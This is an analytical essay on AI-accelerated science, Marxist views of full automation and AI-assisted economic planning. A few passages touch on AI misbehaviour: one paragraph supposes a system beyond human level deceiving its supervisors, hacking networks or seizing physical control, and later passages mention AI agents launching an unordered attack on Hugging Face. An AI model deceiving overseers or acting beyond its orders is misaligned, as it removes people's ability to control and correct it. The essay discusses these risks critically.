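Amodei is most confident about biology, the field he used to work in. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of its progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. At that rate, 5–10 years would produce the 50–100 discoveries that would otherwise take 50–100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

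Making major discoveries ten times faster would bring 100 years of progress in a decade only if the rest of biology sped up as much. If the major discoveries account for half of all progress, and only they speed up, the field as a whole moves 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years of progress. Amodei argues that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. That seems plausible for laboratory research, where a good new tool spreads quickly, but less so for trials in patients.

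He argues from the history of these discoveries that cleverness is the scarce ingredient. A small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many began as small projects that nobody thought promising. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

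The CRISPR example supports Amodei's argument less than it seems to. In 2005, biologists worked out what the repeating sequences were for by comparing them with databases of viral DNA, which were much smaller in the 1980s. Part of the delay therefore came from missing data, which Amodei himself lists as a limit on what intelligence can achieve. The years between 2005 and the first gene editing fit his argument better.

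He expects medicine in the compressed century to reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150. Some of these predictions go beyond the trends he bases them on. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100 years, and the 95% reduction he thinks possible would take almost 150 years. He also concedes that people might not be able to tell within the 5–10 years whether lifespans had doubled.

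### How slow steps limit the whole

Amodei says he could believe in 1,000 years of progress in 5–10 years but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The average speed would be the same if the 1,000 years of progress took ten years, but some experiments take a fixed time, and a single year is too short to repeat them and learn from the mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how much such delays matter. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. AI makes 80 weeks of the work ten times faster, but can't speed up the other 20, in which cells have to grow and animals have to age. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 weeks, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 weeks, and the project would go only five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If *f* is the share of the work that stays the same and *s* is the speed-up of the rest:

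overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

AI can make a process ten times faster only if the steps it can't speed up take at most a tenth of the original time. If they take exactly a tenth, AI would have to do everything else instantly. If they take 5%, the rest has to go 19 times faster.

Amodei could still be right, because the calculation is about how long one project takes and his claim is about how many discoveries arrive each year. If laboratories ran ten times as many projects side by side, they could make ten times as many discoveries without finishing any one project sooner. This would take far more laboratories, animals and patients. Running projects side by side also doesn't help when each discovery depends on the last. If a century of biology were a chain of 20 discoveries that each took five years, including one year of waiting for experiments, an AI that did all the thinking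 instantly would still need 20 years. To fit the chain into ten years, it would also have to cut the waiting to six months per discovery.

Economists at Amodei's company, Anthropic, have since modelled this problem in *How scientists use Claude* (2026), assuming that AI does every non-physical step of research and the budget stays constant. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), output then rises 15–16-fold in fields such as computing and statistics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. The formula above would cap the gain in such a field at 2.5-fold. The economists' figure is higher, presumably because their model lets researchers shift effort towards whatever remains slow. With current AI in widespread use, the model gives gains of about twofold in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry.

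At three to four times the normal speed, a decade of biology would produce 30–40 years of progress, well short of Amodei's century. The model assumes that people still do the laboratory work, so robots could close some of the gap. But the real gain could also be smaller, because the model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials or account for the quality of the AI's hypotheses.

### What Altman, Hassabis and Andreessen promise

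Other well-known visions overlap with Amodei's but differ in their dates and in the evidence behind them.

| | Promise | By when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cures for most diseases and fast growth in poor countries | 5–10 years after powerful AI | How past biological discoveries came about |
| Sam Altman | Cheap superintelligence for everyone, and abundance | AI with new insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, abundance in the 2030s | Current use of AI, including by scientists |
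| Demis Hassabis | A "new golden era of discovery" | After a shakeout of 10 or 15 years | AlphaFold |
| Marc Andreessen | Almost free goods and room for 50 billion people | No date | The history of technology and markets |

TechRadar quotes Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* as saying that humanity is "past the event horizon" but that "the singularity happens bit by bit", so that each step feels manageable. His evidence includes scientists who say AI has made them "two or three times more productive". Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* treats this as a report from experience, but it is only what some scientists told him. His forecast for 2026 is better supported, because AI has produced new insights in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 he was looking past superintelligence and thinking about "the next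 thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

Altman wants developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks him for publishing his essay but accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when Mowshowitz thinks that by default it won't be. That seems a fair criticism of the essay's tone. A gradual start is also weak evidence that people will still be in control at the end.

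Hassabis expects a rougher transition. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expects a shakeout of 10 or 15 years before the renaissance, which would put it around 2036–2041. By July 2026, when he published an essay on the arrival of AGI (available in Dutch in *Eerst studeren, dan roepen*), he thought AGI was just a few years away. If he is right about AGI, his date for the renaissance is not far from Amodei's.

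Hassabis also has the best scientific result to support his case. In 2020 his company's AlphaFold 2 program solved the problem of predicting protein structures, which Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* describes as a fifty-year grand challenge. But AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. Its success shows how much AI can do where good data already exist, and finding a protein's shape is only an early step towards developing a drug.

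In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) calls AI a "universal problem solver" and imagines intelligence and energy becoming so cheap that physical goods cost no more than pencils. He says he is not a utopian, but titles that passage "Not Utopia, But Close Enough". His evidence is the record of earlier inventions, such as vaccines and Green Revolution crops, and economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create. This is a good argument that technology has made people richer, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how soon AI would cure a particular disease, and his claims are hard to test without dates.

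### Proofs are cheap to check

AI has achieved the most in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes an AI-generated proof about multiplying large tables of numbers, which OpenAI released in November 2026. According to the proof, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with about *n*^2.37 for the best earlier method. Many researchers had expected to reach *n*² eventually, but the proof rules that out. AI therefore both improved the method and found a limit that greater intelligence cannot remove.

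Results like these come fast partly because computers can check them. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A proof checker verifies every step, so an AI can fail thousands of times and keep only what works, without anyone having to grow cells or recruit patients.

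The physicist Matthew Schwartz argues in a guest post for Anthropic that most of science isn't like that. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* describes how his search for problems that suited Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months. In particle physics, Claude's calculations included 15 integrals that nobody had computed before. But many results were technically correct and scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz also admits that he tends simply to agree with Claude outside his own field.

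### More ideas than anyone can test

Most scientists have seen smaller gains. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. That is enough to do about 1.2 times as much work in a 40-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

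People who build these tools describe the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate "the coming wave of AI-generated ideas" as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, says the difficulty is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

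AI could help with that choice. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments remain the slowest step, an AI can compare earlier results with far more hypotheses than a person could, and so design a better next experiment. If one well-chosen experiment replaces five poor ones, the slow part of the work shrinks. The calculation above treats that part as fixed, so better choice of experiments is probably the best reason to think that biology could exceed the modelled speedup of three to four times. However, in the biomedical work described in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), human experts still chose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

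So far, scientists mostly use AI for tasks other than gathering data or coming up with ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's figures for Claude look similar. Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but only 11.5% of Claude sessions, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's report. Coming up with ideas, which the surveyed scientists considered most important for discovery, accounts for 4.2% of sessions. An AI program sorted the sessions and often got the exact task wrong in tests, so the finer details are uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

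Faster research might also become narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, and the study first appeared in December 2024, before current agents existed. But the narrowing fits Amodei's point about data, since AI draws researchers towards questions where data are already plentiful.

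### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Patients need treatments that work in people, and AI is already good at some early steps in developing them. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, at least as well as leading human experts.

AI-discovered drugs have a mixed early record in clinical trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, well above the industry's historical average. In phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% succeeded, roughly in line with that average. The phase II sample was small, but the pattern would make sense if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was not much better than people at figuring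 out how diseases work.

One of the more encouraging results came from rentosertib, a drug the company Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a fatal lung-scarring disease. Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on the placebo. The trial was too small and short to show whether the drug saves lives.

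All this is little evidence about the systems of 2026, because a drug designed with them this year could not have finished its trials yet. Amodei argues that trials would get faster too. He reasons that many drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit, whereas regulators approved the highly effective mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. This is a good point about drugs with large effects, but the vaccine trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading and enough volunteers soon caught it. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to run until some participants would have become ill without the drug, however well it works. Better early tests for the disease could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that the tests predict who gets ill.

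### Why would AI stop at the level of a Nobel laureate?

Some people think Amodei's vision is too modest. He imagines a system a little better than the best humans, then describes the following decade as if it stayed at about that level. But millions of Nobel-level AI researchers would presumably build something better, as I. J. Good argued in 1965. Amodei could then be understating both the benefits and the danger, because a far more capable system might need fewer experiments but would be much harder for people to supervise.

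Amodei replies in a footnote that he thinks AI probably will build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. Once a system is clever enough, he argues, its progress is limited by the speed of cell growth, missing data and legal requirements, and more intelligence doesn't remove those limits.

The reply is more convincing about the benefits than about the danger. A medicine has to be tested in cells, animals and patients before anyone should trust it. Hacking a computer network or deceiving a supervisor doesn't require such slow testing, so extra intelligence may remain useful there for longer. Seizing physical control would still face some of the same obstacles as curing disease, because weapons and factories take time to build. Even if Amodei is right about how fast medicine would improve, his footnote doesn't show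 that a system far beyond human level would be safe.

### Cures that don't reach people

The opposite objection is that most people stay ill for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Tuberculosis has been curable for decades yet still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Better AI wouldn't by itself fund clinics or make governments run them honestly.

Amodei accepts much of this. He is less confident about ending poverty than about inventing cures, and he names corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatments among the obstacles. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5–10 years of powerful AI. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, twice what the fastest-growing East Asian economies managed. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current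 income per person in 5–10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, 20% growth gives roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Reaching China's level would therefore take the full decade, or longer once population growth is counted.

He also points out that an invention can make delivery easier. People can catch malaria repeatedly, and each case needs treatment, but a vaccine that worked after one dose would need only one visit. Genetically altered mosquitoes might stop the disease from spreading without anyone visiting a clinic. A good vaccine and a determined campaign eliminated smallpox even from very poor countries.

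The objection therefore holds more for some diseases than for others. Even the richest patient can't buy a cure for Alzheimer's or many cancers today, so new knowledge would help a great deal. For tuberculosis, money and working health services matter more than new knowledge.

Research institutions can also get in the way. *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, an essay by a neuroscientist in Persuasion, argues that universities judge researchers by publications and grants, which rewards projects that reliably produce papers. About 10% of grant applications succeed, so few scientists can risk spending years on an uncertain idea. With AI, many will write more papers of the same kind. Amodei would reply that he means an AI that runs whole research programmes and has no career to protect. But it would still need laboratories and money, and for now the people who control those mostly work under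 these incentives.

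## Would full automation end capitalism?

Amodei, Altman and Andreessen describe what AI could produce in more detail than who would own it. For Marxists, ownership is the main question. They define capitalism as a system in which a minority owns the factories, land and machines, and most other people have to work for that minority in return for wages. If machines did all the work, nobody would need to pay wages, so full automation would end capitalism in that narrow sense.

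Marxists who welcome automation usually argue that it would destroy profit and open the way to a society that owns its machines in common. Karl Marx's economic theory explains in much more detail why profit would fall than how the machines would come under common ownership.

### Value, surplus and machines

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), starts from the fact that people exchange different goods in definite proportions, such as so much corn for so much iron. He argues that the two must contain equal amounts of something, and concludes that it is labour, because corn and iron are useful in different ways and the only other property he finds in both is that people worked to produce them. For Marx, a good's value is therefore the labour time that an average worker needs to make it with the normal methods of the day. When English mills adopted power looms, the labour needed to weave cloth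 probably fell by half. Hand-loom weavers took as long as before, but an hour of their work now produced only half an hour's value.

Suppose a worker takes four hours to produce goods worth a day's wages but works for eight. The employer gets the other four hours for nothing. Marx calls the value produced in those hours surplus value, and he treats profit, interest and rent as shares of it. In his account, machines only pass on their own value to the product, as a spindle does to yarn.

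Value in this sense differs from wealth. In his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx criticises German socialists for writing that labour is the source of all wealth, because nature is just as much a source of useful things. A fully automated economy could therefore be very wealthy yet, in his terms, produce no new value.

In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx argues that competition drives employers to replace the workers who make them rich. The first firm to use a better machine has lower costs than its rivals but can still charge close to the old price, so it earns extra profit. The rivals then have to buy the machine too, the price falls, and the extra profit disappears. Every firm now employs less labour for each pound it has invested, and the average profit rate has fallen.

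### The falling rate of profit

Marx measures the rate of profit as

*s* ÷ (*c* + *v*),

where *c* is the value of machinery and materials, *v* is wages and *s* is surplus value. In Marx's own figures, *v* and *s* stay at 100 while *c* rises from 50 to 400, and the profit rate falls from 66⅔% to 20%. The same calculation works for a more automated economy:

| | *c* | *v* | *s* | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
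| Before automation | 80 | 10 | 10 | 11.1% |
| After automation | 95 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| After automation, with unpaid workers | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5.3% |
| After automation, with much cheaper machinery and materials | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.1% |

In the first two rows, workers produce as much for their employers as for themselves. The profit rate still falls by more than three-quarters, because there is much less labour to take a surplus from. Cutting wages can raise profit, but the remaining workers add only 5 units of value in total, so profit can't exceed 5 even if they work for nothing. Marx says that two labourers working 12 hours a day can't produce as much surplus as 24 who work two hours each, "even if they could live on air".

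Total profit can rise even as the rate of profit falls. In another of Marx's examples, the workforce grows from two million to three million, and total surplus value rises by half while the profit rate drops from 33⅓% to 16⅔%. But for total profit to rise in this way, employers have to hire more people. Marx thought that technology that reduced the total number of workers "would cause a revolution", because most of the population would no longer have a place in the economy.

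The last row of the table is the biggest problem for the argument. Automation also makes machinery and materials cheaper, and if *c* fell from 95 to 20, the profit rate would return to its original level. Marx includes cheaper machinery, lower wages and foreign trade among the counteracting influences, and he concludes that the law is only a tendency, whose effects become pronounced under certain circumstances and over long periods. He doesn't prove that the value of machinery must grow faster than the influences that offset it. Marxists still argue about this, and Reading Capital's *Chapter 13* notes that the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich rejects the law altogether.

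The formula is undefined at full automation. Marx values machinery by the labour needed to make it. If machines built all the machines and mined all the materials, *c* would eventually fall to zero along with *v* and *s*, leaving zero divided by zero.

### The "Fragment on Machines"

Marx came closest to discussing this extreme in *The Fragment on Machines*, part of his 1857–58 notebooks, now called the *Grundrisse*. According to *General Intellect*, the German text was not readily available until 1953, and Italian Marxists then shaped how people read it.

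Marx imagines an industry so mechanised that the worker stands beside it as "watchman and regulator". Output depends less on hours worked than on the "general intellect", his term for the scientific and technical knowledge a society has built into its machines. But profits still depend on labour time, even as capitalists try to reduce it to a minimum. Marx expects production for exchange to break down under this contradiction. Afterwards, people would measure wealth by their free time.

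Marx isn't describing full automation, because his workers still supervise the machines. He also doesn't expect the machines to change owners unaided. He writes that workers "must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour", and only then does free time grow for everyone. Even so, his account is easy to read as a prophecy about AI, and technosphere.blog's *Marx's technosphere and the AI powered transition to postcapitalism* (2026) calls it a "concrete utopia" that bold institutional changes could now bring about.

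He may not have kept to this view either. The Fragment is a draft, and Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that Marx wrote it before he had developed some of his most important concepts and that he overcame it in *Capital*. *Marx against Marx* also considers it out of step with the main current of his thought.

### Profit without workers

Most economists reject the premise that only labour creates value. Marx reaches it by ruling out everything else that goods such as corn and iron might have in common, but both are also scarce and wanted. On the standard view, prices depend on what buyers will pay and on the cost of every scarce input, including land and machines. Marx himself reports that eighty years of Brazilian diamonds had fetched less than 18 months' produce from the country's sugar and coffee plantations, although the diamonds had taken much more labour. He suggests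 that diamonds had never sold at their full value, but an economist today would probably conclude that labour time doesn't determine their price.

If scarce machines can generate income, their owners don't need workers to make a profit. An automated mine that sold £100 million of ore a year and spent £80 million on energy, repairs and new equipment would leave its owner £20 million without employing anyone. Competitors would reduce that profit if they could easily open similar mines, but not if there were only a few good deposits.

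A Marxist can reply that workers elsewhere produced the £20 million and the mine captured it through prices. Marx thought that competition evens out profits between industries, so a firm with few workers can earn as much as one with many. But in a fully automated economy there are no workers elsewhere, and the owner could still swap the ore for other firms' products and end up richer. A Marxist could say that this income is no longer capitalist profit, which may be right as a definition but wouldn't help people who owned nothing.

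Another Marxist argument starts from demand. OhmyNews' *AI 창업자도 주장하는데... 과연 '기본소득'이 대안일까* asks who would buy the goods that AI makes if most people had lost their wages. The lost spending could cause a severe slump during the transition. Capitalism wouldn't necessarily collapse, because rich owners could buy luxuries, data centres and rockets from one another, and governments could give everyone else an income.

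One recent Marxist argument suggests that capitalism could continue with AI workers. According to Hughes (2026), the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly argues in *Free Robot Labour* that sufficiently advanced AI agents could themselves be labourers who produce surplus value. Capitalists would then have reason to let the agents sell their labour, and the agents would become allies of human workers. If Kelly is right, replacing every human worker wouldn't abolish surplus value or exploitation.

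Free-market critics object to Marx's history as well as his theory. Fischer, in *AI Hammers in the Final Nail in Karl Marx's Coffin*, points out that two centuries of machinery made workers far more productive and raised living standards, whereas Marx had expected growing misery. This is strong evidence against Marx's prediction about industrial machines but weaker evidence about AI, because those machines still needed people to operate them. Fischer also argues that AI is replacing managers and strategists before manual workers, the reverse of the order Marx's theory requires. But salaried managers who own no company also live by selling their labour, so eliminating their jobs would enlarge the group Marx expected to revolt.

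### The newer versions

Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* relies more on falling prices than on the rate of profit. Copying software costs almost nothing, so free competition would push its price towards zero and the developer would never recover the cost of writing it. Companies prevent this with patents, copyright and monopolies, which keep plentiful things scarce. Bastani expects solar power, gene editing, laboratory-grown meat and asteroid mining to create the same problem in energy, medicine, food and minerals.

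Software does cost almost nothing to copy, but that has been true for decades, and some software companies are among the most profitable businesses in the world. Almost free copying is compatible with capitalism as long as the law protects the owner. Bastani wants a popular movement to win elections, expand free public services and bring finance under social control, because he doesn't think communism will arrive automatically. But the movement couldn't rely on abundance to win, because it would have to beat the owners of the automated industries while they still had the money to resist.

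In *AI Is reviving Chinese Marxist economics* (September 2026), Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former finance minister of Greece, describes Chinese Marxists who rely on the state instead. He says they have long feared a "rent trap", in which competition drives down industrial profits, investors move their money into property and other assets that earn rent, and industry decays. China has about $25 trillion in savings from its trade surplus that could also go into such assets, and the collapse of the property developer Evergrande nearly set off the trap.

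In their view, American AI companies make the problem worse by renting out AI agents and taking surplus value from industries that AI has barely changed. Chinese companies use AI to produce goods, including vegetables, and release it as open source so that even the smallest manufacturer can use it. If the labour needed in every industry fell to zero at once, goods would lose almost all their exchange value. A state that didn't depend on profit could cope with that loss and distribute the goods according to need.

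Ordinary economics supports part of this, since prices fall towards costs when every competitor can use the same cheap technology. But land would remain scarce, so people who spent less on manufactured goods could bid more for housing, and the rent trap might get deeper. The argument also lacks a reason why officials in control of such an economy would give it up. Varoufakis himself asks whether the state would wither away or produce a parasitic elite. His evidence that these ideas are gaining influence comes mainly from conversations with unnamed economists. One of them had told him two years earlier that "only a tiny minority" of colleagues took Marx seriously.

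Nicolas Villarreal, who writes for the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, focuses more on what AI can do. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) criticises the left-wing press for treating AGI as marketing or hysteria, citing the mathematical problems that AI has solved and the attack on Hugging Face. But he accepts that there is an AI bubble and that most of the mathematics applied known techniques in new places. He expects AGI by 2040, "with all the associated risks", and thinks it will bring a new phase of class struggle and a new economic logic.

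In 2023 he had written, in Cosmonaut's *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, that class struggle, rather than "the hidden inner logic of an alien intelligence", would decide AI's course. That position is harder to defend once one accepts the risks of AGI, because if an AI system could take control for itself, its goals would matter as well as which class was winning. Even without a takeover, the owners could win a new phase of class struggle, so such a struggle would not necessarily lead to common ownership.

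Zhao Levi has publicly changed position. As Chapman (2026) recounts in *AI Socialism*, Levi's *Anti-AI Manifesto* attacks the AI industry, but much of it is about what AI could do for a liberated society. It considers a democratic "caretaker" system that would do most necessary work. Levi wants unions and communities to resist harmful uses of AI while cooperatives and public institutions build alternatives, until these are strong enough to replace the private companies. In September 2026 Levi published a self-critique, admitting that the manifesto had announced a revolutionary answer before there was an organisation that could debate and adopt it. Levi now wants the Democratic Socialists of America to set up a working group on AI and draft proposals for its 2027 convention.

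In that self-critique, Levi identifies the gap in the plan more plainly than most utopian writers do in theirs. Chapman, who is sympathetic, also asks who would buy the chips and how a small public laboratory would compete for skilled staff. He is more worried about the caretaker, because if one organisation ran the main AI system, it is unclear who could inspect the system's mistakes or refuse to use it, even if the public formally owned it.

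### Doubts on the left

Some socialists doubt that full automation is coming. Aaron Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) argues that jobs have become scarce and insecure mainly because economies have grown slowly, as too many countries compete to sell the same manufactured goods. If robots were replacing workers quickly, output per worker should have been rising quickly, but it wasn't. Benanav thinks people could create a society of abundance without full automation, by reorganising work and sharing it out.

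This explains the decades before 2020 well, but the book came out before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so it can't show what AI will do next. Benanav's political point doesn't depend on the forecast, though. If sharing depends on how people organise society, better machines won't bring it about by themselves.

Capitalism might also stop short of full automation because workers are cheap. *Capital Vol. III* includes an example, which Friedrich Engels reworked from Marx's notes, of a product that costs a capitalist 20 shillings: 17½ for materials, ½ for wear on machinery and 2 for wages. A new machine cuts wages to 1 shilling but raises the wear to 1½. The cost is still 20 shillings, so the capitalist has no reason to buy the machine. It would save labour overall, because some of the work it replaces is unpaid, but the employer saves only the wages. Very cheap AI could remove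 this obstacle, but low-paid work might survive long after machines were able to do it.

In *Marx on AI*, the British economics writer Chris Dillow (2026) objects to the word "we" in discussions of how society should use technology. He argues that capitalists mostly make that choice, and that they often choose technology that gives them more power over workers as well as higher output. Barcode scanners and CCTV made it easier to monitor low-paid staff, and some employers installed expensive machinery to break unions. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2026) likewise treats AI as the latest stage of a long struggle between capital and labour rather than a neutral advance. If this is right, companies will develop AI in ways that protect their control, and people who want common ownership can't assume that the machines they inherit will suit it.

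Dillow takes the argument too far when he says that AI only seems to control people and in fact carries out its owners' domination. He cites the Hugging Face attack as a case of a product appearing to have power over its makers. Ownership explains who built those agents and who profits from them, but not why they launched an attack that nobody had ordered.

### Who would take over the machines?

Marx thought full communism required a change in work as well as abundance. In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, he describes a communist society that begins by giving people certificates for the hours they work, after deductions for things like new equipment, schools and support for those who can't work. They exchange the certificates for goods that took the same amount of labour. This is still unequal, because a stronger worker can earn more and a worker with children must share the same income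 among more people. Only in a "higher phase" could society adopt the principle "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" Goods would have to be plentiful by then, and people would have to be free of narrow occupations and want to work.

He adds that who owns the means of producing goods determines how a society distributes them. If a few companies owned the machines, they could decide who got the goods and on what terms, however cheap the goods were to make.

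Marx explains how ownership would change in a later chapter of *Capital Volume One*. He predicts that fewer people will own capital, while factories bring workers together and teach them to cooperate. The workers become a disciplined class, "always increasing in numbers", and eventually take over from the owners. Full automation would undermine this process, because workers who aren't needed can't stop production by going on strike. As AI replaced more of them, there would be more to share, but they would have less power to demand it.

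Open-source AI could give everyone a copy of the software, but running millions of copies takes chips, buildings and electricity, which have owners. This weakens the argument in MDZ's *Inteligencia artificial vs. marxismo* that Marxist ideas about capital don't fit software that anyone can copy for free. Running the copies also takes workers, at least for now. Chapman proposes that data-centre technicians, model developers and power-grid workers elect councils with access to budgets, safety reports and plans for using AI. These workers could stop the machines only while the companies still needed them, so anyone who hopes to reach common ownership this way has a strong reason to act before full automation.

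## Could AI plan an economy without markets?

Workers who took over the machines would still have to decide what to make with them. Steel that goes into a power station can't also go into a hospital. In a market economy, prices guide most of these choices, and the socialist calculation debate is about whether planners could do without prices. The opponents of planning had largely won by the turn of the century, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), but AI has reopened the debate.

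### From a war economy to Hayek

Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, got the idea for moneyless planning partly from war. Governments at war decide what they need and direct industry to make it, and Neurath thought they could do the same in peacetime. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* explains, he wanted planners to describe whole ways of life in physical terms, such as food, housing, illness and hours of work, and then choose between them by judgement. He rejected both money and labour time as common units. After the First World War he worked on socialising the economies of Bavaria and Saxony, until the central government arrested him, according to *Otto Neurath, 1882–1945* (1997).

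Ludwig von Mises, who had briefly and reluctantly helped Neurath during the war, became his best-known critic. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) asks how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would use labour, iron, coal and machines, but save other resources by making transport cheaper. Nobody can subtract tonnes of coal from hours of work, so planners need a common unit. Markets provide one in prices, which form when owners bid against each other for coal and iron. Mises argues that if the state owns all the mines and ironworks, no real prices for their products can form.

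Counting labour time wouldn't solve this. Mises imagines two goods that each take ten hours of work in total, but one uses twice as much of a scarce raw material. A planner who counted only hours, as Marx's labour theory of value suggests, would value them equally.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel, tell state managers to minimize their costs at that price, and then raise the price if steel ran short or lower it if steel piled up. In 1967 he described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

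Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already objected that the facts a planner needs never exist in one place. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics lose this kind of detail, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices get round the problem by conveying only what people need to know. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users economise, though few of them know why it rose. Later writers added that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning the people who have it can't fully put it into words.

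*An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) suggests that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed planning to be impossible in principle, though many economists took their arguments as proof that it is. In practice, planners have to obtain information and compute a plan from it, and computers have helped much more with the computing.

### Computing the plan

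Take an economy with two goods. Each unit of power uses 0.2 units of steel, each unit of steel uses 0.5 units of power, and households want 5 units of steel and 20 of power. The planners have to cover what households want and what the industries use:

steel = 5 + 0.2 × power

power = 20 + 0.5 × steel

Putting the second equation into the first gives steel = 9 + 0.1 × steel, so the plan is to make 10 units of steel and 25 of power. The power stations use 5 units of the steel and the steelworks uses 5 units of the power, which leaves households with the 5 units of steel and 20 of power they wanted.

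A computer can also work out the answer in rounds. Making the 5 units of steel and 20 of power for households takes another 4 of steel and 2.5 of power. Making those takes 0.5 of steel and 2 of power. The running totals of steel and power go from 5 and 20 to 9 and 22.5, then to 9.5 and 24.5, and soon get very close to 10 and 25.

The same procedure works for millions of goods. A complete table for 200 million products would have 40 quadrillion entries, but almost all of them would be zero, because making any one product, such as a bicycle, directly uses very few of the others. If each product directly used 100 others, the computer would have to store only 20 billion numbers.

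Planners also have to choose between different ways of making the same thing. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming for problems like this. It finds the best plan that limited resources allow and produces "shadow prices", which measure how much the planners would gain from a little more of each scarce resource. Suppose the power stations in the example can't generate more than 25 units. Households could then have 6 units of steel instead of 5, but only 19.5 units of power instead of 20. This gives steel a price of half a unit of power, although nobody has bought or sold any. Shadow prices therefore answer part of Mises's argument, and unlike labour time, they count scarce ore as well as work.

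A 1990 foreword to Mises's essay repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a detailed plan for a single year. In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) cite a 2019 projection by the computer scientist Paul Cockshott that a supercomputer could produce a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. Planning for ten times as many products takes roughly 1,000 times as long with the standard method, but seems to take only a little more than ten times as long with Cockshott's.

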